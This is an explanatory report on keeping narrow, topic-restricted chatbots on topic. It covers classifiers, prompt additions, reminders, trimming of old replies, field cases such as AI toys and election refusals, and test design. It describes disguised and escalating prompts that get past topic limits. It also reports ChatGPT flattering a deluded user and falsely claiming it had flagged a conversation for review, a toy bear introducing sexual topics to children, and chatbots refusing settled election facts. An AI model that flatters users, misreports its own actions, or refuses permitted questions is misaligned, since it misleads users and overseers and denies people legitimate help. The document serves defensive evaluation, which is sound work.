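A classifier can instead write out its reasoning before deciding, which takes longer but may help when the operator's rules are unusual. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained safety classifiers to do this and tested them on custom policies, including bans on financial and tax advice. Adding conversations from NVIDIA's topic dataset to the training data raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.871 to 0.893, but the score barely moved on the benchmark with the bans on financial and tax advice. Full reasoning made the classifier take 2.7 times as long,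 while limiting the reasoning to one sentence added about a third to the time.

#### One message or the whole conversation?

The Singapore and Uber classifiers read only the system prompt and the newest message, so the length of a conversation can't affect them. NVIDIA's classifier reads the whole conversation. None of these studies tested the same classifier with and without the earlier messages under an operator's topic rule, but two other studies show the risks of each design.

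A classifier that sees one message at a time can't interpret references to earlier ones. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that only 36.4% of users' later messages in real chatbot conversations were self-contained. These were general conversations, and a bank's customers may write differently. Blocking messages that the classifier can't interpret annoys customers, but allowing them may let through indirect questions about forbidden subjects.

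Models that read the whole conversation can still misjudge when the subject has changed. In *Beyond Continuity* (2026), Sinha, Steck and colleagues at Netflix joined the openings of unrelated conversations and asked ten models to say, at each user message, whether the subject had changed and which earlier messages were still relevant. On one set of conversations, OpenAI's o3 had an F1 score of 0.97 for detecting changes, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most models did worse when the change came later in the conversation, but the decline was more gradual for models that reasoned before answering.

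Some models also kept relying on earlier messages after the subject changed. At 88% of the real changes, Llama 3.1 8B still listed earlier messages as relevant, even though none were. NVIDIA built its classifier on this model, although the later training may have corrected this error. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

To apply an allowlist, the classifier has to compare each message with the operator's list instead of with the previous message. A customer who moves from cards to branches has changed the subject but is still on-topic, and a gradual escalation might never trigger a check for sudden changes.

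A reasonable compromise would be to give the classifier the operator's list, the latest exchange and the new message. It could then interpret most short follow-up questions, and its input would be about as long at turn 100 as at turn 2. It would still misinterpret some references to much earlier messages. Sinha and colleagues' experiment didn't include an operator's rule, and the Singapore team left conversations to future work, so a bank would have to test this design itself.

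### Prompts added to every question

An operator that can't train the model or afford a classifier can still have its software add text to each user message. Lei and colleagues tried two such additions, which they call *P-ground* and *Q-ground*. *P-ground* tells the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and decide whether to respond. *Q-ground* tells the model to rewrite the user's message as the shortest equivalent question before deciding. The rewrite should remove any on-topic disguise, so that "My card's rewards depend on this integral" becomes a plain request to solve an integral.

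These are the English results, in percent:

| Model | On-topic accepted: no addition | P-ground | Q-ground | Disguised off-topic refused: no addition | P-ground | Q-ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 91.4 | 4.2 | 85.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6 | 86.2 | 88.6 | 24.0 | 96.8 | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1 | 84.4 | 90.8 | 27.8 | 80.0 | 75.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 79.7 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 99.3 | 89.4 |
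| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 37.1 | 92.7 | 18.2 | 69.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 56.6 | 81.9 | 37.3 | 93.8 | 70.6 |

(For GPT-5 and Gemini, the paper's text swaps the two additions. The figures here follow its table.)

P-ground raised Llama-3.3's overall score from 54 to 95, with almost no drop in the proper questions it accepted. No training method in the same study came close. GPT-5 improved only slightly, partly because it had less room to improve.

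P-ground made two of the seven models much worse, though. Gemma-3 accepted only 37% of on-topic questions, and its overall score fell from 64 to 51. If a bank using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite received 950 on-topic questions, P-ground would raise the number refused from about 32 to about 413. With Q-ground, Gemma-3 instead accepted more on-topic questions, but its refusal rate for plain off-topic ones fell from 94% to 64%.

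The effect also varied by language. P-ground raised Mistral's acceptance rate in English but cut it from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. An addition that works for a bank's English-speaking customers may not be safe for its other customers.

It isn't clear why the additions work. Both require the model to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No" to show whether it will answer. The gain may come from making the model decide before it starts writing, rather than from the reminder of the system prompt or the rewritten question. A version that asked only for the decision would have helped separate these explanations. If the decision explains the gain, the results also support making a chatbot label the topic of each question before it answers.

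These tests all used single questions. The benefit might last over a long conversation, because the software would place the addition next to the newest message at every turn. But P-ground only points the model back to the operator's list, which would still be at the start of a long context. An instruction to forget the text above might also make a chatbot ignore the account type that a customer mentioned ten turns earlier. Neither effect has been measured.

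### Reminders during a conversation

In September 2026, Leins and colleagues published the most thorough trial of reminders in longer conversations. They tested current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and compared reminders that differed in timing and content. They measured persona drift, so their results apply to topic rules only by analogy.

Each model played a student with ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, or 14 turns. After every four messages, four language models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. A falling total meant the model was failing to stay in role.

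The researchers tried three kinds of reminder:

- the full description of the role, repeated word for word
- two sentences telling the model to remember the role in its system prompt
- a specific correction, written by another model that compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start

They gave the full description and the short reminder either on a fixed schedule, three times per conversation, or whenever the ratings had moved too far from where they began. They gave the specific correction only when the ratings had moved. These are the average ratings over 1,200 conversations, with the reduction in the rate of decline once the reminders had begun:

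| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when drifting | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when drifting | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction, when drifting | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder helped, but none stopped the decline. Sending reminders when the ratings showed signs of drift worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. It didn't reduce the number of reminders either, since the ratings usually triggered four or five per conversation. A fixed schedule is convenient for a bank because it needs no monitoring, only a few lines of code that restate the rules every few turns.

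Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than the short reminder, which suggests that a bank should restate its list of permitted topics instead of just telling the chatbot to remember its instructions. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed the strong and moderate versions of the role separately.

The specific correction did far better than the others, but the comparison favoured it. The model that wrote the corrections was given the same ratings for all 18 symptoms that the researchers used to judge success, so it could specify exactly which symptoms the student should show more of. A bank could imitate this by using a topic classifier to detect that the last few questions had moved towards pensions, then adding a sentence reminding the chatbot that pensions are outside its scope. This might catch a gradual escalation before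 a breach, though none of these studies tried it.

The effect of each reminder was also short-lived. Under the fixed schedule, the ratings hardly changed in the four-message stretches that followed a reminder, but fell by about five points in the other stretches. Some of that difference reflects the steep decline at the start, before any reminders. The researchers also designed each reminder to disappear after the model's next reply. This keeps copies of the rules from filling up the context, but a bank may then need to add the reminder at every turn.

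The reminders may have been less effective because the software put each one in a user message that began with "System:", and user messages rank below the operator's instructions. A reminder in a real system message might work better, if the developer's service allows one in the middle of a conversation. It would also be safer, because a chatbot that learns to obey "System:" text in user messages could obey a customer who typed it.

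#### Repeating a rule or stating it well once

A reminder needs to work better than a good instruction given once, as well as better than no instruction. Liu, Zheng and colleagues made this comparison in a small trial of a different problem, in which a chatbot comes to endorse a user's unfounded beliefs (*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*). They ran 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users under three conditions: periodic "grounding" prompts, a single safety instruction, or neither.

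Automatic judges scored how far the chatbot confirmed the beliefs, from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. But the researchers detected no difference between periodic grounding and the single instruction, which averaged within 0.03 points of each other. With nine simulated users, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, a bank might get as much from improving its system prompt as from repeating it.

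Other evidence on reminders is weaker than it may appear. Gamage states in the abstract that restating the rules gets a model to follow them again, but none of the experiment's three versions tested this. When Robinette and colleagues repeated a rule that a model had broken, only one of their four models improved much.

### Removing the chatbot's earlier replies

The bank's software can remove the chatbot's old replies from the context instead of adding text. If the chatbot imitates its own earlier breaches, this should remove what it imitates.

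Huang and colleagues tested how much a chatbot needs its earlier replies, using real conversations about subjects such as coding, business and creative writing. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2, either the full conversation or one of several reduced versions, and had GPT-5 judge which reply was better. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked best, and often produced better replies than the full conversation. Keeping only the latest exchange was often as good as keeping everything. Keeping the user's messages but none of the chatbot's replies lowered quality modestly, while removing the entire history lowered it a lot.

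The summaries and the latest-exchange version used about an eighth of the context. In some cases the full history made answers worse because the model copied its own mistakes. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of analysis and later asked to switch to another. The model carried over a setting from its earlier reply that was wrong for the new method, but it wrote correct code when that reply was left out.

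The judge also scored whether each reply was "on-topic", meaning that it kept to the thread of the conversation. A chatbot that helpfully continued a discussion of pension funds, for example, would have scored well. No operator had restricted the subject, so the score does not measure whether a chatbot keeps to an allowlist.

Trimming could help a topic rule hold by removing earlier off-topic answers and by shortening the context, so that the operator's rule made up a larger part of it. But it would also remove earlier refusals, which the model might otherwise have imitated. And if the software keeps the user's messages, a disguised question that told the chatbot not to refuse would stay in the context and might still have an effect.

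Another risk is that a summary can preserve the precedent set by the chatbot's earlier advice about pensions, even in a single sentence such as "The assistant compared two pension funds". The bank could have its software summarise only the exchanges that a topic classifier has not flagged.

Trimming can also cause wrongful refusals and wrong answers. If a customer says at turn 3 that she has a joint account and asks at turn 20 how to close it, the chatbot needs the earlier message to identify the account. Keeping only the latest exchange would lose that message, but keeping all of the customer's messages would preserve it with little downside.

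## What has been observed in deployed chatbots

In laboratory studies, researchers choose the topic rule, the questions and the length of the conversation. Outsiders studying a deployed chatbot usually can't see its system prompt, but they can test it, read the figures its operator publishes and collect examples of its mistakes. Outside tests are the most informative, because the testers decide what to ask and can record refusals as well as breaches. Operators' figures can cover far more conversations, but the operator chooses what to release. A single mistake shows only that a failure is possible.

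Almost all of the evidence from deployed chatbots concerns forbidden subjects or general safety rather than lists of permitted subjects, and very little of it compares short conversations with long ones.

### Three talking toys

The best field comparison of short and long conversations comes from children's toys. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the American consumer group PIRG, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested three toys with built-in AI chatbots. The toys were Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default; Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to the xAI model of the same name; and Miko 3, a small robot with a screen.

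None of the toys appears to have had a topic allowlist, which would be hard to write for a toy that is supposed to chat about whatever interests a child. Curio describes something like a denylist in its app, where it tells parents that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". FoloToy didn't claim on its website to have robust limits. The testers couldn't see the instructions that any of the toys ran on.

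They asked about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation, and again in sessions that lasted from ten minutes to an hour:

| Toy | Early in a conversation | In longer sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Miko 3 | Usually referred the child to a grown-up | Remembered almost nothing, so each question was like the first |
| Grok | Often said it wasn't sure and changed the subject | Still refused to discuss weapons |
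| Kumma | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Discussed many sexual topics in detail |

If a question and a spoken answer take about a minute together, these sessions ran from roughly 10 to 60 turns.

In the results that Murray and colleagues published, Kumma was the only one of the three toys whose limits slowly broke down in longer conversations. Some press coverage made the result look more uniform. Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys* relays a claim that the limits of all three toys broke down this way.

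The limits on Curio's toy Grok were odd but did not change with conversation length. With the user's age set to 5, it talked about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology in both short and long conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on violence. Yet when a researcher asked whether they would have weapons as a Norse warrior, the toy declined and suggested a pretend adventure instead. More aggressive prompting may get past the limits on Curio's toys better than longer conversations do. In a New York Times article that Murray and colleagues mention, a different Curio toy responded to such prompting by telling the user where to look for guns, bleach and other dangerous items.

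Miko 3 held up because almost none of the earlier conversation could influence its replies. A researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue, then immediately asked what his favourite colour was, and it couldn't answer. A "Let's Chat" mode let it remember a few prompts at a time. Trimming the context this severely left the toy unable to follow a conversation, and it didn't prevent mistakes on single questions. Miko 3 told a supposed five-year-old that matches might be in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace.

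### The bear that changed the subject itself

Kumma's limits clearly failed during long sessions, but the test can't show that length was the cause, because the researchers also pushed harder in those sessions. In one, they discussed a children's cartoon, then innocent activities for a date, and then introduced a sexual term. In the conversation with the most disturbing content, the researcher raised several sexual topics and kept asking about them. This looks more like gradual escalation than instruction drift. To separate the two, the testers would have needed to ask the same explicit questions at the start of a new conversation. They also give no counts, and they describe the toys' answers as a sample, since the same question didn't always get the same answer.

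Kumma did part of the escalating itself. It tended to end its replies with a question, and it brought up sexual ideas that the researcher hadn't mentioned, then asked about them. In most laboratory tests of escalation, the simulated user supplies every step, but a chatbot designed to keep people talking can supply some of the steps itself, even when the user has no plan to escalate.

A bank's chatbot could do the same in a milder way. Suppose it explains a savings rate and adds, "Would you like to know how this compares with shares?" The customer replies, "Yes, please." A classifier that reads one message at a time would detect nothing off-topic in that reply. The operator could tell the chatbot to offer follow-up questions only on permitted subjects, or to offer none.

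OpenAI, which developed the toy's model, suspended the toy's maker, FoloToy, a day after PIRG published its findings, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a time. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company was conducting an internal safety audit, Moneywise reports. Once Kumma was back on sale, PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kinks. Two new entries on a denylist would be enough to produce that improvement, so it isn't much evidence about how the bear would handle an hour of questions on some other subject.

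Toy makers can also launch such products with little outside scrutiny. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG's researchers later built simulated AI teddy bears in under 15 minutes on three major platforms, and that the platforms required very little beforehand.

For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews products for families, tested Miko 3, Bondu and another Curio toy, Grem. The testers set up child accounts with ages from 6 to 13, asked the toys specific questions, and also played with them freely. They judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, even though all three products had limits on sensitive topics.

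The 27% includes risky advice and inappropriate boundaries as well as forbidden subjects, and it combines deliberate probing with ordinary play, so it isn't a breach rate for a topic rule. It also pools replies from different points in the conversations, so it can't show whether the toys got worse as conversations went on.

### Election questions as a denylist

The best field evidence on topic denylists comes from chatbots that refused to discuss elections. One investigation found factual errors in 30% of Copilot's answers to simple election questions. After this and other investigations, and a request for information from the European Commission, Microsoft and Google made Copilot and Gemini refuse election-related prompts. They did this by adding what AI Forensics calls "moderation layers" in *Chatbots*.

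AI Forensics, a research organisation, then measured how consistently the new refusals worked, using the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Gemini's refusals worked 98% of the time and Copilot's 50%. The web version of ChatGPT showed no additional restriction on elections.

Copilot's record also depended heavily on the language. For prompts about the European elections, these are the shares that it blocked:

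| Language | Blocked by Copilot |
|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Polish | 80% |
| Italian | 74% |
| French | 72% |
| German | 28% |

Romanian, Swedish, Greek and Dutch were also below 30%. The size of a language evidently doesn't explain this, since German did far worse than Polish. Rates differed substantially between the European and US elections, even for identical prompts in the same language. A denylist with one entry should be among the easiest topic rules to enforce, but one of the world's largest software companies enforced it unevenly.

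The percentages count responses to individual prompts, as in the single-question test, but here the chatbots were deployed ones. They don't show how the chatbots would have responded to a voter who kept asking for 20 turns.

AI Forensics also found that the election safeguards in Gemini's web version were missing from its API, the service through which other companies build products on the model. This suggests that the refusals came from something added around the model rather than from its training. So even if a bank's staff see a model refuse a subject in the developer's public chatbot, the bank's own product, built on the same model, might not refuse it.

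Where the refusals worked, they blocked more than they needed to. According to PJ Media's *Google and Microsoft Chatbots Can't Answer 'Who Won the 2020 Election?'* (2024), the magazine Wired put that question to Gemini and Copilot, then asked whether Joe Biden had won, and both chatbots refused each time. They also refused questions about historical US elections. A company worried about errors in an upcoming election doesn't need to block a fact that has been settled for years, but a broad entry such as "elections" covers both. The companies could have blocked only voting procedures and current candidates, though the filter would have had more difficulty separating those topics from other election questions.

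Operators can apparently repair a gap in a chatbot's safeguards once outsiders have measured it in the relevant language. Marsh, head of tech research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes tests of Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot before German state elections in August 2024. The chatbots were still unreliable about elections, although providers said they had introduced blocking. AlgorithmWatch's later study, *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, reports that the group's research substantially improved the reliability of Copilot's safeguards in German.

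These results describe 2024 products. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that by May 2026, researchers were grading the quality of election answers from Gemini and three other chatbots. Nearly 36% of those answers contained at least one factual error, so the original reason for refusing election questions still applied.

### How long real conversations last

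GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, is closer to having an allowlist. It answers questions from official guidance, and its developers check whether its responses "strictly follow" the GOV.UK pages that the software retrieves. Another of the six criteria in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers whether it correctly handles out-of-scope questions. The permitted territory is therefore a collection of documents instead of a list of topic names. That collection is large. People would otherwise have to search about 80,000 pages, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), the announcement that the assistant had become available in the government's app. (GDS is the Government Digital Service, which runs it.)

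The published results of the GOV.UK Chat pilots give a rare indication of how long people talk to a narrow assistant. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team reviewed 419 conversations from the web pilot, containing 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, or an average of 2.6 turns per conversation. In a later trial, 641 people had access to the assistant in a test version of the app and asked 2,670 questions over four weeks, or about four each. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* reports that two large public pilots together had more than 10,000 users and over 26,000 questions.

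A bank's customers may behave differently, and an average of 2.6 doesn't rule out a few very long conversations. But if most conversations are this short, most breaches will probably happen in the first few turns, even if the restriction gets much weaker later. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 off-topic questions, 99% of them in the first few turns and 1% after turn 30. If it answers 2% of the early questions and 20% of the late ones, there will be 198 early breaches and 20 late ones. Preventing all the late breaches would reduce the total by less than a tenth.

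Long conversations still matter. Someone who uses a bank's chatbot as a free general assistant will have longer conversations than a customer who wants to replace a card, and an answer about pensions late in a conversation could do more harm than a recipe early on. But an operator should check the distribution of its own conversation lengths before spending money on reminders for turn 50.

The GOV.UK figures count users and questions without separating people who wandered off topic from people who deliberately tested the limits, so none of them is a breach rate. Operators also have some reason to prefer publishing numbers other than breach rates. The early prototype's results, for example, included nearly 70% of users calling it useful, along with an acknowledgement that accuracy and safety needed work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Santa Clara University's *About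 Chatbot Psychosis*, expects AI companies in general to be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company".

### OpenAI's statement about long conversations

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. It said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

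OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem occurs in real use, because OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher and had no obvious motive to invent this weakness. But OpenAI did not say in the statement how often the problem occurs or after how many turns the decline begins.

The statement also concerns a general chatbot without a topic list. Its safeguards came from the developer's training and from classifiers that block certain replies, not from an operator's rule about permitted subjects. The user in the example is in distress and may not be pushing for anything. A bank's conversations about cards contain much less emotional content, which might help its topic rule last longer, but that rule also has less training behind it than a safeguard against suicide advice. The statement doesn't show which difference matters more.

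The same document reports that the classifiers let through some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was, and that OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds. Operators of topic classifiers should expect similar misses.

OpenAI has since reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. Readers can't tell from a relative reduction alone how many responses still fall short. The remaining share would be 2% to 3.5% if 10% of responses had fallen short before, but 10% to 17.5% if 50% had.

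A May 2026 OpenAI update deals more directly with risks that emerge over time. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which give the model safety context. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they improved safe-response performance by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. Internal testers had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. The summaries resemble a specific reminder more than a repeated rule, because they describe what has happened instead of restating what the model may do. A bank could try something similar by having its software note that a customer has asked about pensions three times and been refused each time. OpenAI still calls recognising such risks a difficult, long-term challenge, and its *Update on mental health-related work* describes new evaluations that simulate extended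 conversations.

In an experiment described by 404 Media, researchers at City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user showing signs of delusion and tested five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the chats went on. A long conversation gives a model more opportunity to drift but also more evidence about the user, which the safer models apparently used. Longer conversations might likewise help a model enforce a topic rule if it could recognise a series of small steps towards a forbidden subject.

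### A million words with ChatGPT

The longest conversation that an outsider has analysed in detail is between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. In May 2025 Brooks became convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics on which the fate of the world depended. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks later let Adler study the transcripts, and Adler (2025) published an analysis in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

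Adler analyzed some of the messages with classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025), more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

The case shows that a chatbot can behave badly for a very long time without anything stopping it. It is weaker evidence that length caused the behaviour. The two percentages describe the whole sample and don't compare the first day with the last. The model was also known for agreeing too readily with users, so it might have scored highly from the beginning. Brooks wasn't trying to break a rule, and ChatGPT had no allowlist or denylist that the conversation could have violated. OpenAI told Nolan that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since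 improved how the product responds to people in distress.

A million English words is more than a million tokens, and GPT-4o, the model Brooks was using, can read only 128,000 at a time. By the end, the model's context was therefore much shorter than the transcript. Perhaps all that persisted was the recent messages, any stored memories and Brooks's own beliefs, which he brought back to the chatbot each day. A user's beliefs can keep a conversation going in the same direction even if the software has removed the earlier messages.

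Adler recommends that companies nudge users to start new chats more often. A narrow chatbot could open a new conversation itself after the customer finishes a task. This would clear the earlier conversation, including any off-topic answers, although a determined user could lead the chatbot off topic again.

The transcript also shows that a chatbot can falsely claim to have reported a problem. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it would escalate the conversation for review at OpenAI, and later that it had submitted multiple critical flags. Both claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. A bank's chatbot might similarly tell a customer that it has notified the compliance team, so the bank should get its record of breaches from its software rather than from what the chatbot says.

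### What a screenshot leaves out

Most people hear about off-topic chatbots through screenshots, such as one of a company's customer-service assistant writing a poem or computer code. A genuine screenshot shows that a chatbot went off topic at least once, but not how often this happens, because people rarely post screenshots of chatbots refusing off-topic requests.

Let N be the number of off-topic requests a chatbot receives, b the share it answers, and s the chance that a user publishes such an answer. The expected number of public screenshots is

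N × b × s.

Suppose that s is 1% for two chatbots. One receives a million off-topic requests and answers 0.1% of them, while the other receives 10,000 and answers 10%. Each produces 1,000 breaches and about ten public screenshots, although the second chatbot's breach rate is a hundred times higher. A famous company will also attract more people who want to get its chatbot to break its restriction, which raises N and probably s.

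A screenshot also usually leaves out the information needed to explain the breach. It doesn't include the system prompt, so a viewer can't tell whether the operator had written an allowlist, a denylist or only a role. It may begin at turn 12, after 11 turns of preparation, or it may show the first thing the user typed. Such an incident is almost no evidence about the effect of conversation length unless someone publishes the complete conversation or lets another person examine it, as Brooks did with Adler.

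People's reports can undercount failures too. In a nationally representative poll by Common Sense Media, only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and another 33% weren't sure. In the organisation's own tests, 27% of outputs were unsuitable, so it concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report.

That comparison sets a share of parents against a share of replies, and testers chose many of the questions because they were difficult. In ordinary play, the share of unsuitable replies could be far below 27%. It is still plausible that parents miss a lot, because they can't report replies given when they aren't in the room. If only 1% of replies were unsuitable, a child who heard 100 independent replies would have a 63% chance of hearing at least one unsuitable reply (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

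### What operators' logs could show

Operators could avoid most of these problems, because their logs can include refusals as well as breaches. A bank could run a topic classifier on its stored conversations, much as Adler ran OpenAI's classifiers on Brooks's, and have people check a sample of the results. For each off-topic question, the bank would record the turn number, the context length in tokens, whether the chatbot had already gone off topic, and whether the chatbot answered. It could then calculate the breach rate at each turn for real customers.

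Even this rate would need careful interpretation, because the conversations that reach turn 20 aren't a random selection. Suppose 1,000 people open with an off-topic question. The chatbot refuses 900 of them, who leave at once. It answers the other 100, who have found a wording that works and keep using it for 20 turns. The breach rate rises from 10% at turn 1 to 100% at turn 20 because the refused users left, even though the restriction didn't weaken in any of the conversations.

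The bank can partly correct for this by comparing early and late turns within the same long conversations. In the example, the 100 people who stayed got an off-topic answer at both turn 1 and turn 20, so the apparent decline disappears. Users may still ask harder or easier questions later on, but this method is much better than comparing all first turns with all twentieth turns.

A bank could hardly publish its customers' private messages, but it could publish the number of off-topic questions and breaches in each range of turns. Public figures on topic breaches are scarce. Uber's production error rates for its topic guardrail are an exception, but they are calculated separately for each message or reply, so they can't show a change over a conversation. Outside researchers can't easily collect the missing data. When AlgorithmWatch tried to study election answers on a larger scale than usual,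 barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on chatbots other than Copilot.

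## How to test a narrow chatbot before release

A bank that hasn't launched its chatbot has no logs to study, so it has to create test conversations. It should score each conversation as a whole as well as each reply. Correct refusals at turns 10, 20 and 30 don't help a customer who gets bad tax advice at turn 40, and even a low breach rate per reply can mean that a large share of long conversations contain a breach.

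### Writing down the boundary

Before the test, the bank's staff should write a few hundred example questions, and at least three people should label each one separately so that testers can tell which answers are wrong. Besides "on-topic" and "off-topic", the labels should cover questions the chatbot should answer only in part and questions where either an answer or a refusal would be fine.

Lei and colleagues left disputed on-topic questions out of OffTopicEval, but real customers will ask them. The bank should keep these borderline questions in its test, have the person responsible for the chatbot decide whether each one is allowed, and report their results separately. If three employees can't agree on whether the chatbot may explain inflation to someone comparing savings accounts, the bank should reword its list of allowed topics before blaming the model.

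The off-topic questions should include many that are close to banking. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a flight-booking app that receives requests to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket. For the bank, similar requests would be questions about pension funds or the tax on savings interest.

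### Testing the complete product

IMDA recommends testing the whole application as a black box, with all its safeguards in place. The bank's tests would therefore include the topic classifier, any reminders, the account lookups and the software that shortens old conversations, since each can change what the model reads or what the customer sees. Reminders in particular need testing within the full application, because in the trials so far they slowed drift but didn't stop it.

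The testers can then switch off one component at a time. If the breach rate rises from 0.5% to 30% without the classifier, the bank knows that the system prompt does little to prevent breaches and that a classifier failure would be serious.

Singapore's Changi Airport had outside firms test AskMax, its chatbot for travellers' questions. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), one firm simulated customers asking about airport topics, while another ran automated attacks in six areas. IMDA lists these areas, which include misinformation, hate, illegal activities and violence. A request for a lasagne recipe fits none of them, so a chatbot could do well in all six and still answer requests that have nothing to do with the airport.

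### Building the conversations

To measure the effect of conversation length, the testers can start with a customer who asks only permitted banking questions. At turns 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50, they copy the conversation, ask an off-topic question in the copy, record the reply and discard the copy. They should use the same set of off-topic questions at each of these turns, and record the number of tokens as well as the turn.

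The longest test should run past the longest session the bank expects. If chats with its human agents rarely exceed 30 turns, testing to turn 50 leaves some margin. A model's "safe turn depth" can't replace this test, because at that depth the model already breaks the rule half the time.

Small differences between depths take many conversations to detect. Suppose the breach rate rises from 2% at turn 1 to 5% at turn 50. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the bank needs about 590 questions at each depth, each in a separate conversation.

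Copies alone aren't enough, because in real use the off-topic questions and their answers stay in the context. The bank therefore needs several kinds of customer:

| Customer | Behaviour | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic | Asks only permitted questions, with off-topic ones in copies | The effect of length |
| Wandering | Moves to related subjects without trying to break a rule | Breaches in ordinary use |
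| Persistent | Repeats a refused request in different words | Whether refusals last |
| Escalating | Takes small steps towards a forbidden subject | Resistance to gradual escalation |
| Continuing after a breach | Starts from a conversation that contains one off-topic answer | Whether the chatbot recovers |

Several models in OffTopicEval refused far less often after a breach, so the last kind of customer is worth including even if breaches are rare. The testers can write the off-topic answer themselves and insert it as if the chatbot had given it. For comparison, they should run the same conversation with a refusal in place of that answer.

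Tests at every conversation depth should also include on-topic questions, to measure wrongful refusals. A chatbot that has just refused five off-topic questions about pensions might start refusing allowed questions about savings accounts too.

### Simulated customers

People would be the most realistic testers, but 300 conversations of 50 turns would take about 250 hours at a minute per turn. A second language model can play the customer with far less human time.

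*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a three-layer test of one company's chatbot. The first layer consists of single questions, the second adds a few follow-ups, and in the third, simulated users try to achieve a goal, such as comparing two options. One run of 108 simulated users took 12 minutes and cost $0.17, not counting the chatbot itself. Maiorano estimates that two human evaluators would have cost $1,080.

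The results support testing whole conversations. In 4 of 15 conversations in the second layer, the chatbot gave an acceptable first answer and then lost the context so badly that the conversation scored zero. Scores were also almost uncorrelated across layers, although this comes from a single run.

But the simulated users' conversations averaged only 3.8 turns and couldn't exceed eight, so they provide no evidence about turn 50. Maiorano also didn't compare the simulated users with real ones. Of the 224 recorded failures, 21 were the simulator's, because the simulated user had acted out of character.

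#### When the simulated customer drifts

The model playing the customer can drift just like the chatbot. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) studied "echoing", in which a simulated speaker abandons its role and starts to talk like its partner. They paired GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine combinations. When they stored the conversation in the usual way, human checkers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair.

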